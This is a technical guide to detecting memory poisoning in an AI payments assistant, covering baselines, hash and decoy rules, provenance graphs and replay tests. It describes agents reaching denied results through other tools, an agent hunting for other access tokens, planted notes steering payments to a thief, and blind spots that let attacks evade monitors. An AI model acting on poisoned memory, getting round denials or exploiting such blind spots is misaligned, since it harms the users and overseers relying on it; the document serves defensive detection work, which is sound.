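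Mehta gives a formula for the uncertainty in a measured share, such as the share of runs that look up the supplier's account before paying. With k independent runs, the measured share is within ε of the true one with probability of at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2k)

At 95% confidence, ε is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.25 for 30. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 185 runs. These are worst-case limits and the actual error is usually smaller, but they show that three runs can establish little.

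A detection team needs to know how widely a single agent's runs spread, and measuring that takes more data than telling models apart. In *Business Arena* (2026), which had agents run a simulated business, the average of five runs distinguished one model from another with a reliability of 0.89, and the average of ten with a reliability of 0.94. Those figures don't measure the spread within one agent's runs.

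Rare behaviour takes even more repeats to observe. If the assistant does something odd but harmless in 1% of runs, 30 repeats have only a 26% chance of showing it even once, while 300 have a 95% chance. At 10,000 runs a day, it would appear about 100 times. Controlled repeats can establish the usual pattern, but examples of rare harmless behaviour have to come from live runs that have been checked. Together they provide the harmless examples for training a detector or setting an alert limit.

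### A new agent without a history

A new agent has no live runs from which to set a baseline, and another agent's baseline is a poor substitute. Mehta found that on coding tasks with the same surrounding software, GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average and Gemini 3 Pro took 81.8, so a limit based on one would not work for the other.

The company can instead give the agent old requests that people handled before it existed, along with a payment tool that records each payment without making it. Some runs should start with an empty memory and others with realistic notes. Like the car assistant, a new agent may ask fewer questions once it has notes, so a baseline from its first day soon becomes outdated.

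For the first few weeks after launch, people can approve every payment. Each properly checked run can go into the baseline, and people can stop approving every payment in a group once it has enough checked runs. Until then, the company has to rely on rules that don't need a model of normal behaviour.

### When to discard a baseline

The team should measure again after any change to the model build, standing instructions, tools or sampling settings. The same applies to changes in how memory works, such as a higher retrieval limit, a new search model or a different method of summarising. To do this, the team repeats a fixed set of requests and compares the results with the old ones. The old baseline no longer applies to new runs if the results clearly differ. If they look alike, the team can keep the baseline provisionally, though 30 repeats before the change and 30 after won't reveal a small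 difference.

Providers can change a model without announcing it. Running the same few requests every day, with the same copy of memory, would help reveal such changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatic tests of this kind, with an alert when consistency changes by more than chance would explain.

A baseline that updates itself from the last 30 days of traffic can miss gradual drift. If an agent slowly stops confirming changes to bank details, each month's baseline will include a little more of the bad behaviour, and no single month will look unusual. The team should also compare new runs with a fixed baseline that it replaces only after a deliberate review.

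If an investigation finds a poisoned entry, the team should use the read records to remove every run whose input contained it, then recalculate the baselines for the affected groups. The team should also keep old baselines, along with the dates and agent versions they covered, because an investigator looking back at 24 March needs to know what was normal for version 12 then.

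## Rules that work without a model of normal behaviour

A new agent has no baseline, and an attack can look normal against an established one, as the payment of 24 March did. Some rules don't depend on how the agent usually behaves or how much its behaviour varies. For example, a program can check whether two hashes match, whether an account is on a list, or whether a payment followed a denial.

Such a check can prove that an account is missing from the supplier records, but not that a payment to it is fraudulent, since somebody may have forgotten to update the records.

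### Protected entries and user boundaries

Some memory entries should change only when a person decides to change them. For the payments assistant, one such entry might be the instruction to confirm new bank details by phone. The team lists these protected entries and keeps a hash of each approved wording outside the memory store.

```
when the log records a memory read:
    for each entry that reached the model:
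        if the entry is on the protected list
        and its content_hash differs from the approved hash:
            alert "protected entry changed"
```

The rule runs on reads, so it also catches direct edits to the database, which bypass the logged interface. The logger must compute the hash from the text it has just read, since anyone who can edit the text may also be able to edit a hash stored beside it. Deletions need a separate alert because a deleted entry never reaches the model.

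Another rule looks for runs that retrieve someone else's memory:

```
when the log records a memory read:
    for each entry in the results:
        owners = the users in the entry's write record
                 and in the write records of its parents
        if any owner is not the current user
        and the store's sharing list leaves out the current user:
            alert "read across a user boundary"
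```

The rule includes the parents because a summary can combine notes from two users. It also needs the sharing list because many stores serve a whole team. For example, an automatic run for the supplier mailbox wrote the March note and a clerk's run read it. Without the list, the rule would raise an alert on a large share of ordinary payments. The rule can't detect MINJA, though, because that attack uses a memory that all users share by design.

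### Payment details from outside sources

An outside source should never be the only authority for a value that controls payments or permissions.

```
when the log records a memory write, update or summary:
    if the entry's origin is external
    and the entry contains
        an account missing from that supplier's records,
        or an approval missing from the approval log,
        or a change to anyone's permissions:
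            alert "outside source sets a controlled value"
```

This rule would have raised an alert on 3 March, 21 days before the payment, for both the account and the invented approval. It would also raise an alert whenever a supplier really changes banks, but someone should confirm such a change with the supplier anyway. Its weak point is that the logger must first find the account number in the note's text.

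The company can make the same comparison when the assistant sends a payment. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a check of this kind, alongside decoy tools and decoy credentials, on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The check flags any transfer, email or web address whose destination isn't on an approved list. In 512 attack runs on each of four models, the approved lists raised 105 to 127 alerts per model, while the decoy tools raised 0 to 59.

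Together, the checks caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini carried out. Rassul and Rashid also report 125 of 125 for GPT-5-mini, but elsewhere they give that model an attack success rate of zero without any defence, so they seem to have counted success in two ways. With two open-source models, the check missed seven attacks because it compared account numbers without removing spaces and did not monitor one field.

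The checks raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, and Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.79%. But those runs were 97 tasks repeated five times on one model, and repeats of a task tend to be similar. If each task is counted only once, the same calculation gives a limit of about 3.8%. A real company also keeps adding suppliers, so its list of them will always be slightly out of date.

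Some systems, like Louck's, enforce such rules before the tool runs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another, FIDES, which labels data for confidentiality as well as trust. Rassul and Rashid note that FIDES requires rewriting the agent's planning layer. An alert on existing logs is easier to add, but it may arrive after the money has gone.

### A denied action that succeeds another way

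Agents often respond to a refusal by trying something else. The worrying case is an agent that gets the refused result through another tool.

```
when the permission check denies a call:
    record the run, the tool and the effect the call would have had
when a later call in that run succeeds through another tool:
    if it has the same effect
    and nobody approved that effect after the denial:
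        alert "denied action completed another way"
```

An effect is a standard description such as "money goes to account X" or "file Y leaves the company". Someone has to write down which effects each tool can have. This is easy for a payment tool but hard for a command line, which can do almost anything. The rule is therefore less exact than comparing hashes.

The rule should apply only after an explicit denial, because agents also retry after a timeout. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) found across 10,152 runs that uncertain outcomes often led agents to repeat equivalent calls, each with a new authorization identifier, so comparing identifiers would miss a repeated payment. A team can add a rule that counts the agent's uses of each approval and raises an alert when the count exceeds what the approver allowed.

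A denial can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a pattern in which an attacker has the agent try a protected action, learns something from the refusal, and sends it out through a later call that looks harmless. The rule above wouldn't connect the two calls because they have different effects. The paper's monitor stores denials as events and can link later calls to them.

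### Exploring or steered

A denial alone is a poor reason to raise an alert. *AC4A* (2026), a design for agent permissions, treats denials as part of normal operation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex, in which an automated reviewer examined 720 actions and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

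At that rate, the payments assistant's 30,000 daily tool calls would produce 21 denials. But Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of one software team's Claude Code sessions included a denial. If the same share of the assistant's runs did, that would be 1,000 runs a day. This is probably too high, because coding sessions are longer than payment runs, but even 100 a day would be a lot to investigate one by one.

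The number of attempts doesn't show whether someone is steering the agent. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes Codex trying to download a Python installer with the Windows utility certutil. When a security rule blocked the download, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another utility, which a second rule blocked. Every attempt used an address on Python's official site, but an intruder would have changed tools in the same way.

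When a call is denied, the source of its target helps explain why the agent made it. If the account, address or file appears in the user's request or in company records, the agent is probably exploring. If it appears only in an email, a web page or a memory entry from an outside source, someone may be steering the agent. The agent's next step is also evidence. Asking for permission is a better sign than reaching the same target by another route.

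Neither sign is conclusive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Anthropic classes this as overeager behaviour that involved no attacker. The alert should depend on what the agent did, and the investigator can work out the cause afterwards.

Designers disagree about whether to tell the agent why an action was denied. Codex receives the reason, and Trębacz and colleagues report that it then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. *KAIJU* (2026) argues that reasons let an agent learn what the rules allow and rephrase its commands, so the paper's system returns only a generic error.

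Coding agents already stop after repeated denials. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts a turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code stops after three in a row or 20 in a session. If the reviewer denied every sixth request, the agent would never reach either Codex limit, because 50 consecutive reviews would contain at most nine denials. Claude Code would stop it at the twentieth denial. But these counts reset in the next turn or session, while a planted note stays in memory.

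A team can limit the number of alerts by grouping each day's denials by agent and intended effect, and listing the affected runs inside one alert. If a poisoned note leads 40 runs to attempt payments to the same blocked account, the team gets one alert. It also gets one alert when 40 runs fail because someone forgot to grant access to an invoice folder, which the team can fix by granting the permission. Grouping by service account works badly here because all 10,000 daily runs share one. A call that succeeds after a denial should still raise its own alert.

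### Decoys

A decoy is a tool, credential or memory entry that no legitimate task needs.

```
when the agent requests a tool call:
    if the tool is a decoy
    or any argument contains a decoy value:
        alert "decoy used"
        suspend this agent's access for 15 minutes
```

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes decoy tools with names such as `admin_shell` and claims that any call to one confirms an attack with 100% precision. It argues that no harmless request leads an agent to call a tool with such a name. The detector's 20 unit tests mainly check that it recognises calls in different formats, so they don't show how harmless agents behave.

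In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a harmless agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened a debugging page, found a decoy key there and used it instead. The system then cut off the agent's access. This happened once, with a small model, but it is enough to refute the claim that only attackers touch decoys.

Where a decoy is placed also matters. In Ghifiardi's first test, an attacking agent ignored the decoys and used a real key that the server leaked, which took six requests. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a decoy key in its place. In a new test with another model, the agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with it closed. With the decoy added, there were still no thefts, but 19 of 20 agents used the decoy key, which identified them and got them cut off.

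The agents in that test already knew where to look, and Ghifiardi used one simulated server and models far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the comparison shows that closing the leak prevented the theft and the decoy provided the alert, two effects that studies of decoys often mix.

In a memory store, a decoy might be a note about an invented supplier with an invented account. The rule should raise an alert only when the decoy account appears in a tool call, not when a run retrieves the note, because a similarity search can return it by accident. Such a note wouldn't have helped in March, because the thief supplied his own account.

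### OWASP Agent Memory Guard

Agent Memory Guard, an open-source program from OWASP, combines exact rules with searches for suspicious text. It sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* lists five detection categories:

- a changed hash on an entry that should never change
- text typical of prompt injection
- secrets and personal data
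- changes to protected fields
- entries of unusual size

A policy file determines whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks an entry. In OWASP's sample policy, a user's identity number can never change, and the guard blocks writes to the user's role and quarantines oversized entries.

The project's benchmark has 55 cases, 40 of them attacks and 15 harmless. The guard caught 37 attacks, or 92.5%, and raised no false alarms. Two of the misses were access keys slightly longer than the pattern allowed, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit. A separate check for sudden growth would catch that entry in normal use, according to Help Net Security, but the benchmark starts each case with an empty history.

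The project's developers chose the 40 attacks by hand, so the 92.5% figure applies to their list and not to the attacks a company will meet. The attacks cover injected instructions, protected fields, leaked secrets and size. A plausible false statement, like the note of 3 March, fits none of these groups.

No false alarm in 15 cases is weak evidence too. If the guard wrongly flags a share f of harmless entries, the chance that 15 independent entries all pass is (1 − f)¹⁵. Setting this to 5%, the usual cut-off for calling a result too unlikely, gives

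f = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

A guard that flagged 18% of harmless entries would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score on this benchmark. If the payments assistant stored one note per run, that guard would raise 1,800 false alerts a day. Lowering the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 1% would take about 300 harmless cases without a false alarm.

### Searching links for memory instructions

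Microsoft's queries look for the links it found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. They search emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links, and all three use the same logic:

1. Keep links whose domain contains `copilot`, `chatgpt`, `gemini`, `claude`, `perplexity`, `grok` or `openai`.
2. Decode the ready-made prompt from the part of the link labelled `prompt` or `q`.
3. Keep prompts that contain `remember`, `memory`, `trusted`, `authoritative`, `future`, `citation` or `cite`.

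The query for clicks is the most useful because it identifies users whose assistants may have received the instruction. It doesn't show whether an assistant stored anything, so someone still has to check the assistant's memory. The query also needs click records from Safe Links, a Microsoft feature that a company may not have turned on.

The keywords are suited to catching advertisers who want an assistant to call them a trusted source, but they would also match a harmless request to summarise an article and cite its sources. As with any filter that looks for particular words or patterns, an attacker can avoid a match by choosing different wording.

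The queries also cover only one route into memory and miss others, such as prompts that users paste in themselves. None of them would have found the email of 3 March, because it contained no link to an assistant. The queries work better for an occasional search than as the main alert. The sample queries cover the past week and can go back up to 30 days, so a team that waits for damage to appear may search too late.

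### Ordinary agents that set off old rules

Companies already run endpoint security software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an intruder. Coding agents now set off some of its rules. Sophos examined seven days of records from Windows computers in June 2026 and grouped the rules that agents triggered by the attacker's tactic:

| Tactic | Share of hits on rules that block | Share of hits on rules that only record |
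|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Execution | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | At most 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | At most 4.1% | 34.0% |

The shares count computers, not separate events. The most common credential rule triggers when a program decrypts passwords or other data saved by a browser. A popular add-on for coding agents does this to automate the browser, and Sophos considers the case it examined almost certainly harmless. In another case, Claude Code closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored data, and listed the credentials saved in Windows.

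These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because they don't include the number of harmless agent runs that set off no rule. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) also cautions that they come from one vendor's customers. The same site's *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026 and that only 5.8% pointed to genuine risks.

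Exempting known agents from the rules would reduce the noise, but it would also exempt an attacker who uses one of those agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes an attack in August 2025 in which malicious code started the coding agents already on victims' computers and had them search for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A rule that exempted those agents would not have raised an alert about the search.

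Sophos recommends tuning some rules for known agents but leaving others unchanged, such as those that detect the reading of stored passwords, which is risky whoever does it. It has tightened an old rule about oddly formatted commands, which agents now write routinely. An exception is safest when it names one agent, one command and one destination. The alert should include the request from the agent's log, so that an analyst can see whether the developer asked for a browser task or a program supplied the prompt.

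### What one cloud platform detects

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists ready-made detectors for agents that run on its platform. More than 30 monitor the programs an agent runs, for example for malicious files, searches for private keys or attempts to break out of the agent's container. Another 14 use activity logs to find problems such as copying a database outside the company. All were still in preview, Google's label for features that aren't final.

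One detector reports an agent identity that keeps triggering permission errors while attempting changes across several services, and rates the finding medium severity. Another reports an agent looking up its own account's permissions, and rates the finding low severity if the request was authorized and high if it wasn't.

None of the listed detectors covers the agent's memory. The payments assistant ran no unusual program in March and received no permission error, so these detectors would probably have reported nothing. The program that monitors running processes also discards its data unless it finds an incident, so it would have left no record of 3 March. A team can use these detectors alongside its own memory rules, particularly for agents that run code, but not as a replacement for those rules.

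## Tracing an action back to a remembered entry

A rule can flag the payment of 24 March because the account is missing from the supplier records, but that doesn't show where the assistant got the account number. Deleting the note should stop further wrong payments if the number came from there, but they may continue if it came from somewhere else, such as a forged invoice.

### From the email to the payment

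An investigator can arrange the evidence as a provenance graph. Each point in the graph is an object or an event, and each arrow means that one used the output of another. For the March payment, the log fields described earlier give a chain of five arrows:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Email → write | The write record names the email as its source. |
| Write → entry | The same record gives the note's identifier, version and hash. |
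| Entry → read | The read record of 24 March lists that version and hash. |
| Read → model input | The read record marks the note as included, and the tool-call record lists it at the step that requested the payment. |
| Model input → payment | The payment goes to the account number in the note. |

Software recorded the first four links as they arose. It couldn't record the fifth, because no log shows which part of the input a model used. The investigator infers that link from the matching account number, and the inference can be wrong if another document in the same input contains the same number.

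*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such graphs, called Agent-BOM after the bill of materials that lists a program's components. The graph has two layers. One holds what outlasts a run, such as the model, the tools and long-term memory. The other holds what happens during a run, including outside inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and their results. Arrows join the layers when a run writes to memory or reads from it. Points and arrows also carry security details, such as the source of a text or whether a user confirmed an action.

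An audit rule in this scheme has four parts:

R = ⟨v_entry, P_back, P_fwd, C⟩

Here v_entry is the point where something looks wrong, P_back is the path back to its origin, and P_fwd is the path forward to its effects. C is the set of conditions that make the whole path a violation. For memory poisoning, C requires that the content came from an untrusted source and that a later run used it in reasoning or in a tool's parameters.

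Li and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, an agent running on GPT-5. In one case, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace folder as a maintenance rule. The agent mistook the rule for a user preference and saved it. In a later session, it retrieved the rule and passed the command to a tool, which deleted the folder.

The audit found two violations along this chain. It traced the memory write back to the outside input and reported memory poisoning. Then, starting from the tool call, it found the same command in the tool's input, traced it to the memory entry and reported tool misuse. A log of file operations would have contained only the deletion, which would look the same if the user had asked for it.

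This case is easier than many because the stored command and the executed command are the same text. If the memory entry were instead a note saying that a supplier's changes need no confirmation, the resulting payment would contain no text to match against it. The evaluation consists of four attack scenarios that the researchers set up, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues also note that the graph will have gaps wherever a framework doesn't log memory reads or the assembly of the model's input.

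### What the order of tool calls can establish

Many monitors have much less information than this graph contains, because they receive the names and times of tool calls but not the contents. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) examined what can be inferred from such limited data about an attack through memory.

In the basic attack, described in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, an agent saves a planted rule that directs emails to the attacker's address, then follows it in a later session. That session's log contains a memory read followed by a send. The current version of the paper concludes that this pattern doesn't work as a detector, and withdraws an earlier version's recommendation to use it as a first filter for alerts.

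The pattern occurs reliably when the agent can get the attacker's address only by requesting a read. Under that condition, a read came before the harmful send in all 289 successful attacks that qualified for the count. The attacks covered four models, two ways of searching memory, and two ways of sending data out (email and document sharing). Leong acknowledges that this result is nearly true by definition, since the agent couldn't have used the address without first reading it.

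The 289 successes are also less evidence than they seem, because they came from only 87 distinct test configurations and repeats of one configuration tend to turn out alike. If n independent configurations produce no exception, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate of exceptions is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

This figure falls below 10%, the limit Leong set in advance, only with at least 35 configurations. The largest of the eight test groups had 33, which gives 10.4%. Leong therefore withdrew every claim to have met the limit, although no exception has been found.

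The pattern of a read before a send doesn't appear in the tool-call log when the framework reads memory. In one comparison with GPT-4.1, a rule that looked for this pattern flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent requested the read and none of the 57 in which the framework read memory. In the framework tests, however, either the agent had no memory tool or its memory didn't contain the address, so a read of the address was impossible. The tests show that an attack can succeed without leaving the pattern, but they don't measure how often attacks would escape detection in practice.

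A memory read logged before an action may also be unrelated to it. In another test, the attacker's address was already in the model's input, and 40 attacks succeeded. In 12 of them, the agent still read from memory before sending, but what it retrieved had nothing to do with the attack. A monitor that used only the order of calls would have linked the send to a harmless entry.

Leong separates these problems with a condition on the graph. A logged read is certain to appear in every attack only if

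for every path π from the stored text to the action, π contains a logged read

A single unlogged path, such as a notes file that the framework loads at startup, breaks the guarantee. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that some read appears in the log. To find out which read carried the harmful text, an investigator needs the identifiers or contents of the entries each read returned.

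These limits apply to monitors that see only the agent's own tool calls. A team that logs the framework's memory reads as separate events can connect an action to the remembered entry, as the read record of 24 March shows.

### A withdrawn explanation

Earlier versions of the study also claimed that agents stop consulting memory once the harmful text is in their input. Leong tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro by placing the attacker's rule in the input of two groups of runs and storing it in memory for only one of them. The agent retrieved the rule from memory in all 108 runs where memory contained it, and in none of the 108 where it didn't, so having the rule in the input didn't stop the agent from checking memory. GPT-4.1 gave the same result. Every request in these tests told the agent to check its memory, so the finding may not hold for requests that don't.

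In the group without the stored rule, 15 runs still tried to retrieve an entry. Ten retrieved only unrelated facts, and four asked for entries that didn't exist. In the remaining run, the agent itself saved the attacker's rule to memory and then read it back. A check of tool names alone would count all 15 as reads before an action.

Leong also withdrew a test on newer models because no published file contains its results. These corrections are a reason to cite the current version and make its remaining numbers somewhat easier to trust. But the study has a single author and draws on the same data as *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, so neither independently confirms the other.

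### Why the pattern is no proof of malice

Suppose the payments assistant reads a supplier's email address from a note and then sends the supplier a payment confirmation. In a poisoned run, it reads the thief's address from a note and sends the confirmation there. The tool calls have the same names and order in both runs, because the assistant has to read an address before using it, whether or not the address is genuine.

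This attack requires the read, but so does much ordinary work. In a test of 13 models with 4,160 runs, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs contained the pattern. If 1% of all runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts on it would be correct, or about one in 26.

The pattern is also a poor indicator of whether an attack worked. Across models, the share of runs with the pattern had almost no correlation with the share of successful attacks (r = 0.031). Some models produced the pattern in every run but never completed the attack.

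The same simple rule had looked much better in Leong's first data set, where it caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of the 601 other runs. But those 601 were also poisoned runs, in which a defence had blocked the attack or the model had refused to carry it out, so the data set included no ordinary work. A trained classifier did slightly better than the rule, but a lookup table with 22 entries matched the classifier, because the 2,520 runs contained only 22 different combinations of the features it used.

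Checking only messages that leave the company still produces many false alarms. In Leong's test, this filter flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside business contacts. It still flagged 45% when it also required an earlier memory read. The equivalent filter would be useless for the payments assistant, since every supplier is outside the company. Comparing the account with the supplier records works better because it separates known outsiders from unknown ones.

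Watching for writes has the same weakness. When the model received the harmful text without a read, the agent often saved it to memory before sending the email. A rule that looked for a write followed by an email flagged 24 of 28 such attacks, but also 22 of 33 harmless runs. Leong then repeated the attacks with the tools' arguments in the log. In all 37 successful attacks that the rule flagged, the saved text was the attacker's, so logged arguments can confirm a link that the order of calls only suggests.

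The absence of the pattern is more informative than its presence. If the assistant sends data to an attacker and the log contains no earlier read, the attacker's address reached the model another way, such as through the user's prompt or a framework read, and an investigator can check those first.

### Reading an entry and acting on it

An incident report can easily slide from "the assistant had read the note" to "the note caused the payment". There is another claim between those two, and each needs its own evidence:

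| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The software read the entry. | A read record lists it. | The framework may have dropped it before the model call. |
| The entry was in the model's input. | The record of the assembled input lists it. | The model may have ignored it. |
| The entry changed the action. | The action is rarer when the same run starts without the entry. | Another entry may have had the same effect. |

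The matching account number in March supports more than the second claim. If the thief's account number appeared nowhere else in the input, the assistant very likely got it from the note. But this inference works only for distinctive values. When a note leads the assistant to skip a check, the payment contains no value that can be matched to the note.

A log can't settle the third claim, which is about what would have happened otherwise. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title that settling such a claim requires running the alternative.

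### Replaying a run without the entry

A replay restores an earlier state of the agent and lets it continue from there. To test one memory entry, the team:

1. restores the conversation, the memory and the state of the tools from just before the entry reached the model
2. lets the agent continue with the entry in its input
3. restores the same state and lets the agent continue without the entry
4. repeats both versions and compares how often the wrong action occurs

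The result depends on where the team restarts the run. The March note was in the input from the first model call, and the payment was the third tool call. If the team restarted just before the payment, the model might already have written the thief's account number into the conversation. Removing the note would then change little, and the team could wrongly conclude that the note didn't cause the payment.

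Deleting an entire entry can create a second difference, because the framework may fill the gap with the next search result or the agent may lose a harmless fact that it needs. The team can instead remove only the account number and the claimed approval from the note. It should make the same change in any summary of the note, or the false claim will still reach the model.

Published methods differ in how they treat chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, keeps everything before it and reruns everything after it. It counts the step as a cause of the failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. This test is lenient when the agent's behavior varies between runs, because a rerun with the original step might also have succeeded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats a step under the same model and settings and measures how the distribution of outcomes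 shifts. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a memory, and warns that the two can differ for reasons unrelated to memory. Comparing how often each outcome occurs over many replays handles this problem better than comparing two single runs.

Like the baseline repeats, replays have to run against simulated tools, or they could send the thief more money. The simulated tools also have to return what the real ones would have returned on 24 March. If the invoice lookup returned today's data, the assistant would find the invoice already paid and stop. Recorded responses cover only the calls the assistant made in the original run, so the simulator also needs responses for any new calls it makes during a replay.

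The replays should also use the same model build as the original run. If the provider has retired that build, the replays show how the newer model behaves and are weaker evidence about what happened in March.

### How many replays are enough

Suppose the team defines the wrong action as a payment to any account that isn't in the supplier records. In this invented example, the assistant makes this mistake in 2% of replays without the note, perhaps because it copies an account number from an old email. The rate is 20% with the note, though the team doesn't know this yet.

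The team runs 20 replays with the note and raises an alarm if at least three end in a wrong payment. If each replay has the same probability p of a wrong payment and doesn't depend on the others, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1 and 2

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k replays out of 20. If the note has no effect, p stays at 0.02. The chances of zero, one and two wrong payments are then 66.8%, 27.2% and 5.3%, which leaves 0.7% for three or more. This is the false-alarm rate. With p = 0.20, the same three chances are 1.2%, 5.8% and 13.7%, which leaves a detection rate of 79%.

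| Replays | Alarm at | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 6.0% | 93% |
| 20 | 3 or more | 0.7% | 79% |
| 20 | 4 or more | 0.06% | 59% |
| 40 | 4 or more | 0.8% | 97% |

These rates apply to the replay test of one entry, not to monitoring live runs. Increasing the replays from 20 to 40 catches most of the cases that 20 miss, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

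The calculation assumes that the replays are independent. A cached response or a fixed random seed can turn 20 replays into 20 copies of one result. Temperature zero has a similar effect, and Leong warns that identical prompts at that setting often produce identical outcomes. The team should therefore run every replay at the agent's normal temperature with a fresh seed, and restore the same copy of memory each time, as it does for the baseline. If it pairs a replay that includes the note with one that omits it, the two can share a seed, but each new pair needs a different one.

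The test also depends on the 2% error rate being accurate. If the assistant's true error rate without the note were 5%, an entry with no effect would raise an alarm in 7.5% of tests, about ten times as often as at 2%. Twenty replays without the note are too few to confirm the rate, because at a true rate of 2% there is a 67% chance that none of them produces an error. Harmless runs of the same task from the baseline can help if their input contained no outside entry.

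Twenty replays with the note and 20 without may be too few to show that the note caused the wrong payment. Suppose four wrong payments occur with the note and none without it. If the note had no effect, all four would still occur in the replays with the note 5.3% of the time. More replays, or a narrower definition of the wrong action, would make the result clearer. For example, payments to the thief's exact account should almost never occur without the note, so even a few of them would be strong evidence.

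Even a clear result only shows how often wrong payments happen with and without the note, not whether the note caused the one on 24 March. If the agent makes a wrong payment in 20 of 100 runs with the note and two of 100 without it, and the note never prevents a mistake, then 18 of those 20 wouldn't have happened without the note. The investigator could therefore estimate a chance of about 90% that the note caused this particular payment.

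### When the input contains many entries

Testing each entry separately requires one set of replays with every entry in place, plus one set per entry with only that entry removed. Two notes reached the model in the March run, so it needs three sets, or 60 replays at 20 per set. The original run took about 14 seconds from the memory read to the payment, so 60 replays in a row would take about 14 minutes. That's acceptable in an investigation, but doing it for all 10,000 daily runs would add 600,000 replays a day.

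More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm, independent tests of 50 harmless entries have a 30% chance of raising at least one.

Copies cause a different problem. If two notes contain the thief's account, the assistant can still find it after the team removes either one, so both notes look harmless. *MemCredit* (2026), a method for judging which memories help a web agent, deals with this by defining the effect of an entry m relative to a set S of other entries:

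Δ(S) = V(S ∪ {m}) − V(S)

V is the measured result of a run, such as the rate of wrong payments, and Δ is the change in V when the entry m is added to the set S, giving S ∪ {m}. If memory holds two copies of the entry, Δ is close to zero when S already contains the other copy, so the entry's effect is visible only when S contains neither.

Testing every possible set of entries quickly becomes impractical, since ten entries form 1,024 sets. It takes fewer tests to start by removing all entries from outside sources at once. If the wrong payments continue at the same rate, those entries weren't necessary for them, and the team can look elsewhere. If the payments stop, the team can restore each entry on its own, with the others still removed. This also finds copies, because each one is tested without the others. It misses entries that do harm only in combination, so if no single entry brings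 the wrong payments back, the team has to test groups.

### Estimating the effect while the agent runs

Replay is usually too slow for a payment that has to go out in seconds. *DriftGuard* runs replays in advance and trains a model on them to predict what a new replay would show.

To build the training data, its researchers stopped an agent before each action and made two continuations for each memory the agent had retrieved. One used the memory as it was, and the other used a version from which GPT-5.6 Sol had removed suspected harmful instructions while keeping the harmless facts. Both continuations started from the same saved state with the same random seed. They then answered four yes-or-no questions about the cleaned version:

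- Did the agent's next action change?
- Did a successful attack disappear?
- Did a violation of the task's rules disappear?
- Did a failed task succeed?

The researchers repeated each pair three times and took the majority answer to each question. They then trained a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate the probability of a "yes" to each question from what was available before the action: the task, the conversation so far, the memory being scored and the other retrieved memories. In live use, a memory's risk score is the highest of the four estimates. If the score reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent continues.

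In one of the paper's examples, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address, and only cleaning that memory stops the theft of the user's credentials. A scan of the text alone would instead flag a different memory, which looks suspicious but has no effect.

*DriftGuard*'s average precision on one attack collection fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the conversation so far was left out. Average precision measures how well it ranks harmful memories above harmless ones.

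The researchers also tested a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless memories. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, *DriftGuard* then caught between 55% and 73% of the harmful memories, depending on the attack collection. Claude Opus 5, which received labelled examples but no training on the replays, caught between 40% and 56%. In the hardest collection, about 4% of memories were harmful, so roughly one flag in five would be correct at this setting. That's too many false flags for a person to review, but it may be acceptable if each flag triggers an automatic rewrite.

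*DriftGuard* did considerably better as a defence. Across three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from between 20% and 77% to between 3% and 6%. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks. The protection added 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay took roughly 20 times as long. Rewriting accounted for about 80% of the added time, so alerts alone would add about 0.3 seconds.

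The training method changes one memory at a time, so it can miss two copies of a false claim or several fragments that are harmful only together. The majority vote also misses weaker effects, because at least two of the three pairs must show a difference. If a note raises the rate of wrong payments from 2% to 20%, only about one pair in five would show a difference, and the vote would detect the effect about one time in ten.

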